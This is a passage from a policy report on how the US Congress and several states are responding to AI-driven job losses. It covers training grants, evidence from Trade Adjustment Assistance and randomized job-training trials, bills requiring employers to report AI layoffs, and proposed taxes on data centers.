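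Workers can already get some federal help with tuition, mainly through Pell grants, which go to students with low incomes. Since July 1, 2026, the grants have also covered job-training programs lasting from eight to just under 15 weeks. Nadworny (2026) reported in *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify* that only 12 states had set out how colleges could apply when the change took effect. For a program to qualify, at least 70% of its students must finish, and at least 70% of those who finish must find work.

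Pell grants for longer programs generally exclude anyone who already has a bachelor's degree, which rules out many of the office workers AI might displace. An accountant with a bachelor's degree could use a grant for a 12-week course but not for a two-year nursing degree. The scholarships would add most to existing aid if they paid for longer programs and were open to college graduates.

### The bills that center on training

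Other members of Congress would fund training without first raising unemployment benefits. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, covers six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. Their training support consists of pilots, grants and employer tax credits.

The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026 would use grants to pay for training in digital skills and in working with automation, for people who have lost their jobs or are at risk of losing them. Representative Brad Schneider, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the House version on February 13, 2026, according to congress.wiki (2026), an unofficial site that summarizes bills. The Senate version is S. 3877. One set of grants would provide $40 million a year from fiscal 2026 to 2030, or $200 million in all, according to the site's *Investing in Tomorrows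 Workforce Act of 2026*. The money could go to the wrong regions or occupations, according to the same summary.

The AI Workforce Training Act is probably the bill with the employer tax credit, since the other five work mainly through grants, data collection, layoff reports or a commission. In June 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, backed a separate proposal that would also give tax credits to companies that train and hire workers. It aims to expand partnerships between employers and colleges, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026).

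A tax credit for companies that train their current staff can help those workers keep their jobs. An insurer could retrain its claims staff to supervise the software that now handles routine claims, and it would have a reason to choose useful courses because it would employ the graduates. But the credit does nothing for people already laid off, and some of the money would go to companies for training they would have provided anyway. Grants to colleges and local agencies can reach the unemployed, though graduates still have to find an employer.

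Several other bills include some training money or research:

- The Workforce of the Future Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, supports, would provide $90 million in Labor Department grants for training in the professions that AI affects most, as FedScoop reported.
- The Banks and Hickenlooper bill on better data would order a study of how to design faster and more effective retraining for workers displaced by AI, according to Senator Hickenlooper.
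- Kelly's bill would fund paid work that carries a credential as well as job training.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a more ambitious bill on July 21, 2026, three months before Wyden released his draft. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would create a National Workforce Transition Board to support training in response to AI and other new technology. Workers would get individual training accounts. Eligibility would depend on labor market conditions, so workers would not have to prove that AI was the sole or main cause of losing their jobs.

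Some supporters of training see it as an alternative to taxing automation. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *Reforms to the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Could Help Workers* calls for changes to the main federal job-training law and argues that a "robot tax" would discourage companies from adopting useful tools. That argument depends heavily on training being effective enough to make up for a lost career.

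### What Trade Adjustment Assistance did for workers

Congress has combined income support with tuition before, in Trade Adjustment Assistance. It created the program in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and made it easier to get in 1974. The program was one result of politicians' worries over the past century about job losses from trade, technology and changes in energy, which Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes as much like today's worries about AI.

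The program paid for training and helped with the cost of job searches and moving. When regular unemployment benefits ran out, workers in approved training could keep drawing the same weekly amount. In the program's last full version, regular benefits and these additional payments could together last up to 130 weeks, six months longer than the two years Roll Call reported for Wyden's bill.

The two main modern evaluations reached opposite conclusions. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, by Peter Schochet, Ronald D'Amico, Jillian Berk and colleagues (2012), compared participants in 26 states with other people from the same areas who had lost manufacturing jobs and claimed unemployment insurance. The two groups were matched on characteristics such as age, education and past earnings.

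Participants worked and earned much less than the comparison group in the first two years, when many of them were in class. By the fourth year they had nearly caught up in employment but still earned about $3,300 less that year. Participants who trained did better than those who only drew the income support. A companion analysis estimated the program's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

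Benjamin Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a large gain in earnings instead. Groups of workers petitioned the Labor Department for help, and the department assigned each petition to an investigator more or less at random. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so Hyman could compare otherwise similar workers who had different chances of getting help. If workers with lenient investigators later earned more than those with strict ones, the help was the likely reason.

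Using Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers, Hyman estimated that approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained but were about $50,000 ahead in total after ten years. They were more likely to be employed and earned more when they worked. In the areas with the worst job losses, they were also more likely to switch industries and to move somewhere with better prospects. The lasting gains seemed to come from the training rather than the extra weeks of benefits.

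The studies differ in at least three ways that help to explain the gap:

- **Time.** The costs of retraining come first and the gains later. A study that ends after four years counts all of the lost pay but only part of the benefit. Many of the workers in the 2012 study also finished training during or just after the recession of 2007–2009.
- **Comparison group.** People who can quickly find a good job have little reason to enroll in a long course. Participants may therefore have had worse prospects than the people they were matched with, in ways that age and past earnings don't capture. That would make the program look worse than it was.
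- **Workers.** Hyman's result applies to borderline petitions, the ones that a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. The effect on workers with a clear-cut case could be larger or smaller.

Hyman's study is better evidence of whether the program helped, because near-random assignment deals with the second problem and ten years is long enough to see the gains. Hyman found that workers in the program earned more over the decade as a whole, but that their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of it.

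Earnings gains also depend on what people study. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005), in *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers*, followed displaced workers in Washington State, some of whom took community college courses. A year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. The gains were about 14% for men and 29% for women from technical, math and science courses, and close to zero from other courses. The study was not randomized, so some of the gain may reflect who chose which courses.

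Even the better results take years to pay off. Suppose a worker could earn $40,000 a year without retraining, and a year of study means giving up $30,000 in pay. Leaving out tuition, this is how long the higher earnings would take to make up for the lost pay:

| Courses | Gain in earnings | Extra pay per year | Years to recover $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all courses | 9% | $3,600 | 8.3 |
| Men, technical courses | 14% | $5,600 | 5.4 |
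| Women, all courses | 13% | $5,200 | 5.8 |
| Women, technical courses | 29% | $11,600 | 2.6 |

Transition wages of $600 a week for 26 weeks would total $15,600 and roughly halve these payback times for the worker. The public would bear that part of the cost. For a 60-year-old man taking an average course, retraining would probably not pay off before retirement, with or without the wages. AI could also shorten the time that younger workers benefit from retraining, by changing the occupation they trained for.

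### What a test of cause involves

Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped taking petitions on July 1, 2022, when its authorization ran out. Workers already in the program could keep their benefits. Congress had usually renewed the program as part of a deal on trade agreements, and there was no such deal that year.

Workers could get help only if at least three of them, their union, their employer or a state agency filed a petition. Labor Department investigators then asked the company for its sales and production figures, and often asked its customers whether they had switched to imports. The imports had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, which the law defined as a cause that was "important but not necessarily more important than any other cause."

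That standard was fairly generous, since workers could qualify even if their company had several problems at once. Even so, the outcome depended partly on luck, because investigators disagreed about similar cases. That disagreement is what allowed Hyman to treat the choice of investigator as a kind of lottery. Of two groups of workers with equally good claims, one could get up to 130 weeks of income and free tuition while the other got only ordinary benefits.

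A test for AI would probably be harder to apply. Customs officials record what enters the country, so an investigator could at least check whether imports of a product had risen. No one keeps a similar record of the tasks that companies hand over to software. A petition would depend largely on what the employer said, unless Congress also required employers to report AI layoffs.

AI could also cause many job losses at companies that don't use it but supply companies that do. Suppose a bank installs an AI system to answer customers' questions and cancels its contract with a call center. The call center then lays off 200 people, and its managers may not know why the bank left. Trade Adjustment Assistance had the same difficulty with suppliers, and from 2002 it covered some of their workers under a separate set of rules.

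Definitions also caused disputes. For years the program covered only companies that produced an "article." The Labor Department turned down computer programmers whose work had moved abroad because it held that software was an article only if it came on something physical, such as a disk. It changed that policy in 2006, after programmers challenged it in court. A program for workers who lose jobs to AI would need similar decisions about what counts as AI, and the answers would keep changing as companies built AI into ordinary software.

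Perhaps the biggest weakness of Trade Adjustment Assistance was how few people it reached. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas that faced more competition from Chinese imports with areas that faced less. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments to residents rose by about $58 a person. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for 23 cents of that. Disability insurance, which pays people who are unable to work and does not retrain them, accounted for more than $8.

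Congress could avoid the test of cause by using the "dislocated workers" category in the existing job-training law. The category includes people who have been laid off and are unlikely to return to their old industry or occupation. A state agency can judge that likelihood from job openings and hiring trends without knowing what caused the layoff. All four payroll clerks from the earlier example could qualify if payroll jobs were disappearing in their area.

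Warner's use of labor market conditions works similarly. It would include some people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and miss some who lost their jobs to AI in places or occupations that are otherwise doing well. Those errors seem easier to accept than the trade program's because they would follow from published figures anyone could check, rather than from an investigator's reading of one company's motives. If Wyden's bill requires proof that AI caused the layoff, that requirement would be the most useful part of the bill to change.

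### Randomized trials of job training

Trade Adjustment Assistance has never had a randomized trial, but other federal training programs have. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Howard Bloom, Larry Orr, Stephen Bell and colleagues, 1997) reports a trial of a program for low-income people at 16 sites around the country. The researchers chose at random which applicants could enroll. Over 30 months, the offer of a place raised women's earnings by about 10% and men's by about 5%.

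A later trial also included dislocated workers, who are closer to the people Wyden has in mind. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Kenneth Fortson, Dana Rotz, Paul Burkander and colleagues, 2017) reported on more than 34,000 people in 28 areas. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-on-one help from staff, and the third could get that help plus money for training.

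One-on-one help raised earnings, but adding money for training produced no measurable further gain over 30 months. That is discouraging for the bills that rely on training grants, though the trial may understate the value of training. Many people who were offered only the one-on-one help found and paid for training in other ways, so the two groups got fairly similar amounts of it. Thirty months may also be too short for gains to appear, as it was for the trade program. The result is a good argument for funding advisers, who cost much less than courses.

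Sector-based programs have done much better. They train people for particular jobs in an industry that is hiring locally, usually with employers' advice on what to teach. They also screen applicants, teach workplace skills and help graduates find jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four randomized evaluations and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training. Most of the gain came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations rather than from getting more of them into work.

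Workers displaced by AI may not gain as much. The programs served low-wage workers, many of them young, who had little to lose by changing fields. A laid-off software developer or claims manager may already earn more than graduates of these programs do. The programs also turned away many applicants who lacked the basic skills or motivation to finish, so the results do not show what would happen if everyone who lost a job could enroll.

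Results varied between providers too. In the WorkAdvance evaluation, one of the four, the largest gains came from Per Scholas, a New York nonprofit that trained people for entry-level computer support. Another New York provider in the trial had little or no effect on earnings. AI systems can increasingly do computer support work, so the course's past success doesn't guarantee that it will raise earnings now.

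Effective training programs are also expensive. Year Up, which gives young adults six months of classes followed by a six-month internship, raised participants' earnings by about $7,000 a year. It cost about $28,000 per person, according to David Fein and Jill Hamadyk (2018) in *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth*. At that cost, the $90 million in the Workforce of the Future Act would train about 3,200 people, and the $40 million a year in the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act would train about 1,400 people a year, while millions are unemployed.

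GovAI questions whether pilots, grants and tax credits could expand fast enough if AI displaced workers more quickly than past technologies did. Besides money, sector-based programs need employers who will help design the courses and hire the graduates. Companies that took Year Up's interns covered more than half of its costs. Fewer companies would be willing to do that in a recession, when the most people would want to retrain.

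## Requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI

The government could better target training grants and transition wages if it knew which jobs AI was eliminating. On November 5, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Warner, the Democrat who later proposed the workforce transition fund, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI.

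### The case for measuring first

Warner said "good policy starts with good data" in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2025). Hawley cited forecasts that AI could raise unemployment to as high as 10–20% within five years, and said Americans need "an accurate understanding of how AI is affecting our workforce."

Forecasts vary so widely that Congress could easily prepare for the wrong problem. GovAI says that overreacting could waste money, while doing too little could leave workers without help. Eric Gastfriend runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group that supports the bill. He said policymakers can't train people for the right jobs unless they know where jobs are disappearing and where AI is creating them, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for agencies to report AI-related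 job cuts*.

This information is also hard to collect later, because by 2029 a manager who knew why a department shrank in 2026 may have forgotten or left the company. A reporting rule also costs the government very little compared with higher unemployment benefits.

Lawmakers can start measuring AI layoffs and pursue other responses before the results come in. Warner, for example, proposed the transition fund eight months after the Clarity Act.

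### What the Clarity Act would make employers count

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) covers every publicly traded company, whatever its size, and every federal agency. The Labor Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to decide which private companies to add, considering factors such as their number of employees, revenue and industry. Each employer would report four numbers for its U.S. operations:

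- people it laid off, if the layoffs were "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating their work;
- people it hired, if the hiring was substantially due to its use of AI;
- jobs that someone held in the previous quarter and that it has decided not to fill, for the same reason as the layoffs;
- people it is retraining because of AI.

Employers would have to report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Labor Department would have to publish a summary on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website and send it to Congress within 60 days of the quarter's end. Every second quarter, it would also analyze the net effect on jobs. If a company in Florida laid off a worker on January 10, it would have to report the layoff by April 30, and the department would have to publish the figures by May 30, by which time the worker's unemployment benefits would have run out.

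The count of unfilled jobs may be the most useful of the four, because many companies shrink by not replacing people who leave, and layoff figures miss that. But the bill counts only jobs that someone recently held, so a growing company that planned 50 new jobs and gave the work to software instead would not report those jobs.

The reports would also miss layoffs at outside contractors. In the earlier example of the bank and the call center, the bank would report zero because it laid off none of its own staff, and the call center might not know that AI caused its layoffs.

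Warner also said the bill would show "what jobs are being eliminated," but employers would have to report their industry and not the occupations of the people they laid off. An insurer that reported 300 layoffs might have cut underwriters, programmers or clerks, and a college deciding which courses to offer would need to know which. The Labor Department could ask for occupations, because the bill lets it request other relevant information.

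The bill has no penalty for employers that fail to report. A separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a government agency, but "substantially due" is vague enough that a company could defend a wide range of figures.

However, the bill might hurt companies that report honestly. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called it "a scarlet letter" in an interview with CIO Dive, a trade publication. He expects companies that report AI job losses to be attacked for it. There is some support for that worry in the bill, which requires the Labor Department to publish the data behind its reports and provides confidential treatment only for private companies. The bill also allows the department to collect the figures through an existing survey. That could reduce the problem, because federal statistical agencies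 normally promise not to identify the companies that answer.

Federal agencies could find the reports awkward too. FedScoop reported that the Trump administration has often defended its cuts to the federal workforce by pointing to what AI can do. The bill would require agencies to report how many of those layoffs were actually due to AI.

Representative Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, introduced the House version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (H.R. 9352), on June 18, 2026, with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and James Moylan, a Republican who represents Guam. The bill has sponsors from both parties in each chamber, although Moylan, as a territorial delegate, cannot vote on final passage. Its reporting requirements match the Senate's word for word, so after seven months of debate the bill still did not define "substantially" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Alla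 Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester who supports the bill, told CIO Dive in 2025 that it needed clearer definitions of jobs lost and created because of AI.

### One layoff, several honest answers

Suppose a publicly traded office-supply company with 1,000 employees loses a tenth of its sales. In the same months, it installs AI software in customer service and billing. It then cuts 200 jobs, 140 of them in those two departments. Its managers believe they would have cut 100 jobs because of the fall in sales alone. They also say that if sales had not fallen, they would have laid off nobody and let the staff shrink as people left.

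How many of the 200 layoffs did AI cause? It depends on how the managers read the question:

| Question | Layoffs attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| How many people now have their work done by software? | 140 |
| How many would have kept their jobs if the company had not adopted AI? | 100 |
| How many would AI have cost their jobs if sales had held up? | 0 |

The Clarity Act covers layoffs due to AI taking over the "functions performed" by the workers, which supports a count of 140. But the phrase "substantially due" supports a lower number, because weak sales would have eliminated some of those jobs anyway. The figure of 100 is also flawed because it relies on the managers' guess about what would have happened without AI.

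A company might also lay people off to free up money for AI, without software taking over any of their work. CIO Dive reported that Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025 to create a leaner structure and, an executive wrote, to help it invest in its "biggest bets." Read strictly, the bill would leave out people laid off only to pay for those investments. It is also unclear what a company should report if it cuts staff because it expects AI to do their work next year.

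George Borrello, a Republican state senator in New York, gave a smaller example while opposing a reporting bill there. A business that uses ChatGPT for its marketing instead of hiring someone has arguably lost a job to AI, but Borrello wasn't sure it would count. He argued that the state could find out more by surveying employers, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026).

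### Why companies might report too many or too few

Companies have reasons to slant their answers, and collecting thousands of reports would partly average out random mistakes but not those that mostly run in one direction.

Andy Challenger, whose firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, tracks layoff announcements, told Bloomberg Government that businesses had been reluctant to blame AI for layoffs because they feared a public backlash. He said this was perhaps changing as executives tried to justify their AI spending to shareholders (*Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*, 2025). Blaming AI can make a company with falling sales look modern rather than weak. Horsford said too many companies already use AI "as cover to push workers out" (*Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, Rep. Steven Horsford's office, 2026).

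Challenger counted about 17,000 job cuts linked to AI in the first nine months of 2025. By the end of November the total was 54,694, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, so more than two-thirds came in October and November. A few large layoffs could explain part of the jump, but executives may also have become more willing to mention AI.

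Companies also have different incentives when filling out a government form than when making an announcement to investors. Mentioning AI on the form would do little to attract investment but could still bring bad publicity. This suggests that required reports would tend to undercount layoffs caused by AI.

Employers' incentives would change again if taxes or benefits depended on what they reported, and figures good enough for statistics could become unreliable. An employer taxed for each job it replaced with AI would have a strong reason to report none. If laid-off workers could get transition wages only when AI was the cause, a sympathetic employer might blame AI to help them, at no cost to itself.

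### What New York's checkbox has found

New York has tried a simple version of this since March 2025. State and federal laws known as WARN acts require larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. New York's notice form has a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

No company had blamed AI or automation by October 2025, a state Labor Department spokesperson told Bloomberg Government. A little more than a year after the change, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed either one, according to the National Law Review. Giella reported the same result on December 3, 2026, but said it covered "the year since" the change, so the count may be no more recent than spring 2026.

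The result is hard to believe if employers are answering accurately, especially as the question covers any kind of automation. Suppose automation contributed to layoffs at just 5% of the companies that filed. If each company answered honestly and independently of the others, the chance that none of 160 would tick the box would be less than 1 in 3,000. At 1%, it would be about 1 in 5. So either automation played almost no part in these layoffs or some companies are not disclosing it.

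Challenger's count makes the second explanation more likely. Companies blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts nationwide in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the cuts the firm tracked. This count is not directly comparable to the New York figure, because Challenger counts jobs rather than companies and a few very large layoffs can make up much of the total. Still, it would be odd if companies that blame AI in public never filed a notice in New York.

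Unclear instructions are probably part of the reason. When Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the question, employers had no guidance on how to present the information or how the state would use it, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, was still asking for guidance in December 2026. He told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts and whether employers must answer.

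The form also misses many layoffs. New York requires employers with at least 50 full-time workers to file a notice if they plan to lay off 250 people, or at least 25 who make up a third of the staff at one location. The office-supply company in the example could cut 200 of 1,000 jobs at a single site without filing, unless it was closing a whole unit. A company that stops hiring doesn't have to file a notice either.

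New York's legislature has since passed a broader requirement, the AI Labor Information Act. Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report each year on the workers they displaced because of AI, the hours they cut or added, the jobs they created and the positions they left unfilled, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The state would publish the results by industry, region and business size.

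Unlike the Clarity Act, this bill would fine companies that did not file, at $500 a day, or up to $182,500 a year. The fine should produce more reports, but a company could avoid it by filing a report full of zeros. The bill passed the state Senate by 38 to 22 and the Assembly by 105 to 35 in June 2026. Hochul had not signed it by early September, when lawmakers were urging her to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

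Two other states will soon provide more evidence. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required layoff notices to address whether AI or other technology played a part, according to Giella. California's governor signed a similar law on September 30. Starting in July 2027, employers there will have to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, and the state will publish quarterly summaries. The law does not change the existing size thresholds or penalties, the employment law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

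### The other data and study bills

The Clarity Act is the only bill in Congress built mainly around employers' own reports of AI's effects on jobs. Several other bills would collect information in other ways.

| Bill | Sponsors | Introduced | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Republicans Banks, Husted and Marshall; Democrats Hickenlooper and Hassan | December 2025 | Federal surveys and a research hub |
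| Workforce of the Future Act | Democrats Blunt Rochester, Hirono and Schiff | Late 2025 | A study by three federal departments |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Democrat Warner and Republican Rounds | March 2026 | A commission |
| AWARE Act | Republican Walberg | June 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics data |
| AI Workforce Impact Study Act | Democrat Foushee | June 2026 | A study by the Comptroller General |

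The PREPARE Act, the most detailed of these, is the Banks and Hickenlooper bill that would add questions about AI to federal surveys. Banks, who promoted the bill at a hearing on July 29, 2026, said existing statistics "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing," according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The bill would let the Labor Department hire AI experts and set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The department would also follow workers as they moved between jobs affected by AI and develop benchmarks for which tasks AI could automate.

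Companies could volunteer data on their use of AI. Those with good news would probably be the most willing, so the department would have to be careful about treating them as typical.

The PREPARE Act would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. That question is easier to answer than the Clarity Act's. The office-supply company would have to say yes, but its answer would not show whether AI accounted for 10 of the 200 layoffs or all of them. New York's experience suggests that many employers would say no.

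The Workforce of the Future Act, sponsored by three Democrats, would give the Labor, Commerce and Education departments a year to report on which industries, jobs and groups of people AI is likely to affect most. The findings would then guide $160 million in education grants, which are separate from the bill's money for worker training. Anthropic, OpenAI and two unions have endorsed the bill, according to FedScoop's *Amid AI boom, Senate Democrats eye agency-led push to protect workers*.

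Warner and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act on March 11, 2026, according to the Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. A commission can bring in people from business and labor and settle on recommendations that both parties might accept. It would still need someone else to collect the data.

Two narrower bills followed in the House in June. Representative Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, wants the Bureau of Labor Statistics to start collecting data on the use of AI within 18 months of the law's passage. The bureau's current surveys were not designed to provide timely data on employers' use of AI or its effects on hiring, hours and wages, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026). Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, would ask the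 Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, to study AI's effects on the workforce. Her bill had not moved past the House Education and Workforce Committee, according to wtfvote.us, an unofficial bill tracker.

In June a bipartisan pair of House members released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that could also affect layoff reporting. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* that the draft would change how employers handle layoffs and how closely the government monitors AI's effect on jobs. It would also override state AI laws, possibly including the new rules in New York, California and Connecticut.

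### Surveys and payroll records as substitutes

GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, a doubt that applies most directly to the Clarity Act. It also questions whether anyone can identify in advance the workers AI is likely to displace. That second doubt applies most directly to plans for sending training money to threatened occupations.

Hawley and Warner have themselves looked beyond employer reports. In March 2026 they led a letter asking the government's statistical agencies to collect more data on AI, which five Democratic senators and four Republicans signed in all. They pointed out that Congress had already encouraged the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study job losses from AI, in a statement accompanying that year's spending law. The agencies could therefore start on some of this work without a new bill. The letter, in *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better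 Federal Data on AI’s Impact* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026), suggests several changes:

- adding questions about AI and job tasks to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the unemployment rate;
- asking employers in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey about the occupations and wages of people who join and leave;
- asking in the same survey how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to AI;
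- following a new group of young Americans over many years.

Asking employers how many layoffs were related to AI has the same problem as the Clarity Act, though a confidential survey would remove the fear of bad publicity. The question about occupations is more promising because an employer knows that it laid off 12 billing clerks, even if it can't say exactly why.

Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, recommended at the July hearing that the government link business surveys to records of hiring and wages. The Census Bureau already asks businesses about AI in two of its surveys. Employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter, and states use those records to calculate unemployment benefits. Matching the two would let researchers look for AI's effect by comparing jobs and pay at companies that adopted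 it with those at companies that did not.

Suppose the records showed that when sales fell by 10%, companies that did not use AI usually cut 10% of their jobs, while those that used it cut 20%. For a company with 1,000 employees, the difference of 100 jobs would be an estimate of AI's effect, and no manager would have had to name a cause.

Palagashvili also wants employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records. Researchers could then see whether companies that adopted AI were cutting billing clerks while hiring technicians. They could also detect a slowdown in hiring, which layoff notices can't show. Palagashvili told the senators that the data so far on young workers in the most exposed fields look more like slower hiring than layoffs. Adding occupations would mean more paperwork for nearly every employer, but employers already know their workers' job titles.

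Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked the senators for standard definitions so that researchers could make valid comparisons. Without such definitions, one company might say it uses AI because a few employees have a chatbot, while another might say so because software handles most of its customer calls.

Comparisons between companies can still mislead. Companies that adopt AI early may be growing faster or have better managers, so they might have added jobs anyway. They may also take customers from competitors that don't use AI, and those competitors would then lay people off. The comparison would make AI look good for employment when it had only moved the job losses to competitors. Comparing whole regions or industries would catch some of those losses.

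Officials could decide how much training to fund, and in which occupations, better from linked records than from employers' explanations. But the records would not show which 100 of the 200 people at the office-supply company lost their jobs to AI, so officials could not use them to decide who qualifies for a program limited to AI layoffs.

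## Taxing data centers and AI companies to pay for relief

Congress can tax AI without knowing which layoffs AI caused, because it can base the tax on things companies already track, such as a data center's sales or the amount of text a model processes. Three Democrats released plans between August and October 2026 that would tax different things. Wyden would tax the companies that run data centers, and Kelly would tax computer processing and digital advertising. Representative Greg Casar of Texas would tax AI companies on their sales or on the tokens, or short pieces of text, that their models process.

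### Why AI companies should pay

Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, said in the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) that companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause." The same reasoning supports charging a factory to clean up its pollution. Supporters also say the industry can afford to pay. The largest cloud companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026).

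Another argument is that the tax system favors software over workers. Employers pay Social Security and Medicare taxes of 7.65% on most wages but no similar tax on software. Bill Gates, who wants to tax both tokens and robots, said the system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). If software replaces many workers, the government also loses tax revenue just as more people need help.

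However, the companies that sell AI may not gain the most from it. An insurer that replaces 100 claims clerks with a cheap AI service keeps most of the savings. All three plans mainly tax the supply of AI, so the insurer would contribute only if its supplier raised prices.

### Wyden's tax on data center operators

Wyden published a white paper on August 6, 2026, and released draft legislation on October 23 with the unemployment bill. The plan would create an excise tax on data center operators and remove several tax breaks for new data centers. The Senate Finance Committee announcement lists Schumer, Bennet and Warren with Wyden on the unemployment bill but names only Wyden as a sponsor of the tax package.

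The excise tax would apply to an operator's gross receipts, meaning everything its U.S. data centers take in before costs. The white paper proposes a "low single-digit" rate, and the October announcement does not give a number. The operator is whoever runs the data center and can sell its services, even if another company owns the building. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff would exempt:

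- internet infrastructure;
- small corporate IT departments that serve a company's own staff, if the company does not sell AI or cloud services;
- small local operators that do not sell to a hyperscaler.

The tax would also be lower for data centers with older equipment, except those of the largest companies. If assets from before 2024 account for a fifth of the total cost of a data center's assets, its tax would fall by a fifth.

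A company that runs its own AI service in its own data center has no data center sales to tax, so the white paper proposes taxing the biggest companies on either their actual receipts or a minimum estimated from their costs, whichever is higher. Suppose one of these companies has a data center that costs $500 million a year to run, and the rules add $300 million for part of the cost of its buildings and servers. A 25% markup for profit would bring the minimum to $1 billion, and a 3% tax on that minimum would be $30 million.

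The minimum would cover operators with more than about $25 billion in data center assets. It would also cover any data center that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. A smaller company that owns its data center and uses it only for its own AI might therefore owe little.

### The tax breaks Wyden would remove

Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase, instead of over several years. The 2025 tax law made the 100% version permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers*. At the 21% corporate rate, a company that buys $100 million of servers saves $21 million in tax at once. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same total in installments of $4.2 million. Getting the money early is worth about $2.6 million to a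 company that can earn 7% a year on it.

Opportunity zones give tax breaks for investment in low-income areas. An investor who makes a $10 million gain from selling shares can put it into a qualifying fund and delay the tax on it, for five years under the current rules. Compute Law Blog's *Opportunity Zone tax breaks for AI data center investment* explains that if the fund is rural, 30% of that gain is then never taxed, and neither is the fund's growth if the investor keeps the investment long enough. Wyden's staff object that data centers create few lasting jobs in these areas.

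The research credit pays back part of what a company spends on qualifying research. A $1 million credit reduces the company's tax by $1 million, while a $1 million deduction reduces it by $210,000. The October announcement includes the credit among the tax breaks to remove, but the August white paper did not. The white paper instead targeted real estate investment trusts, which generally pay no corporate tax on profits they distribute to shareholders. It would have denied that treatment to their rent from new data centers.

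Wyden's staff argue that demand for data centers is so strong that companies would build them without tax breaks. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, who agrees that they "will be built without all the subsidies." The real estate industry sees the plan as a penalty on one kind of building. Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) notes that data center owners would have to write off equipment more slowly than other businesses.

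### How much Wyden's plan might raise

The white paper and the October announcement include no revenue estimate. The closest published estimate is for a narrower bill that Warner introduced in July 2026, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). That bill would end bonus depreciation only for data centers that use at least 20% of their capacity for AI, and would exempt those with a high environmental rating.

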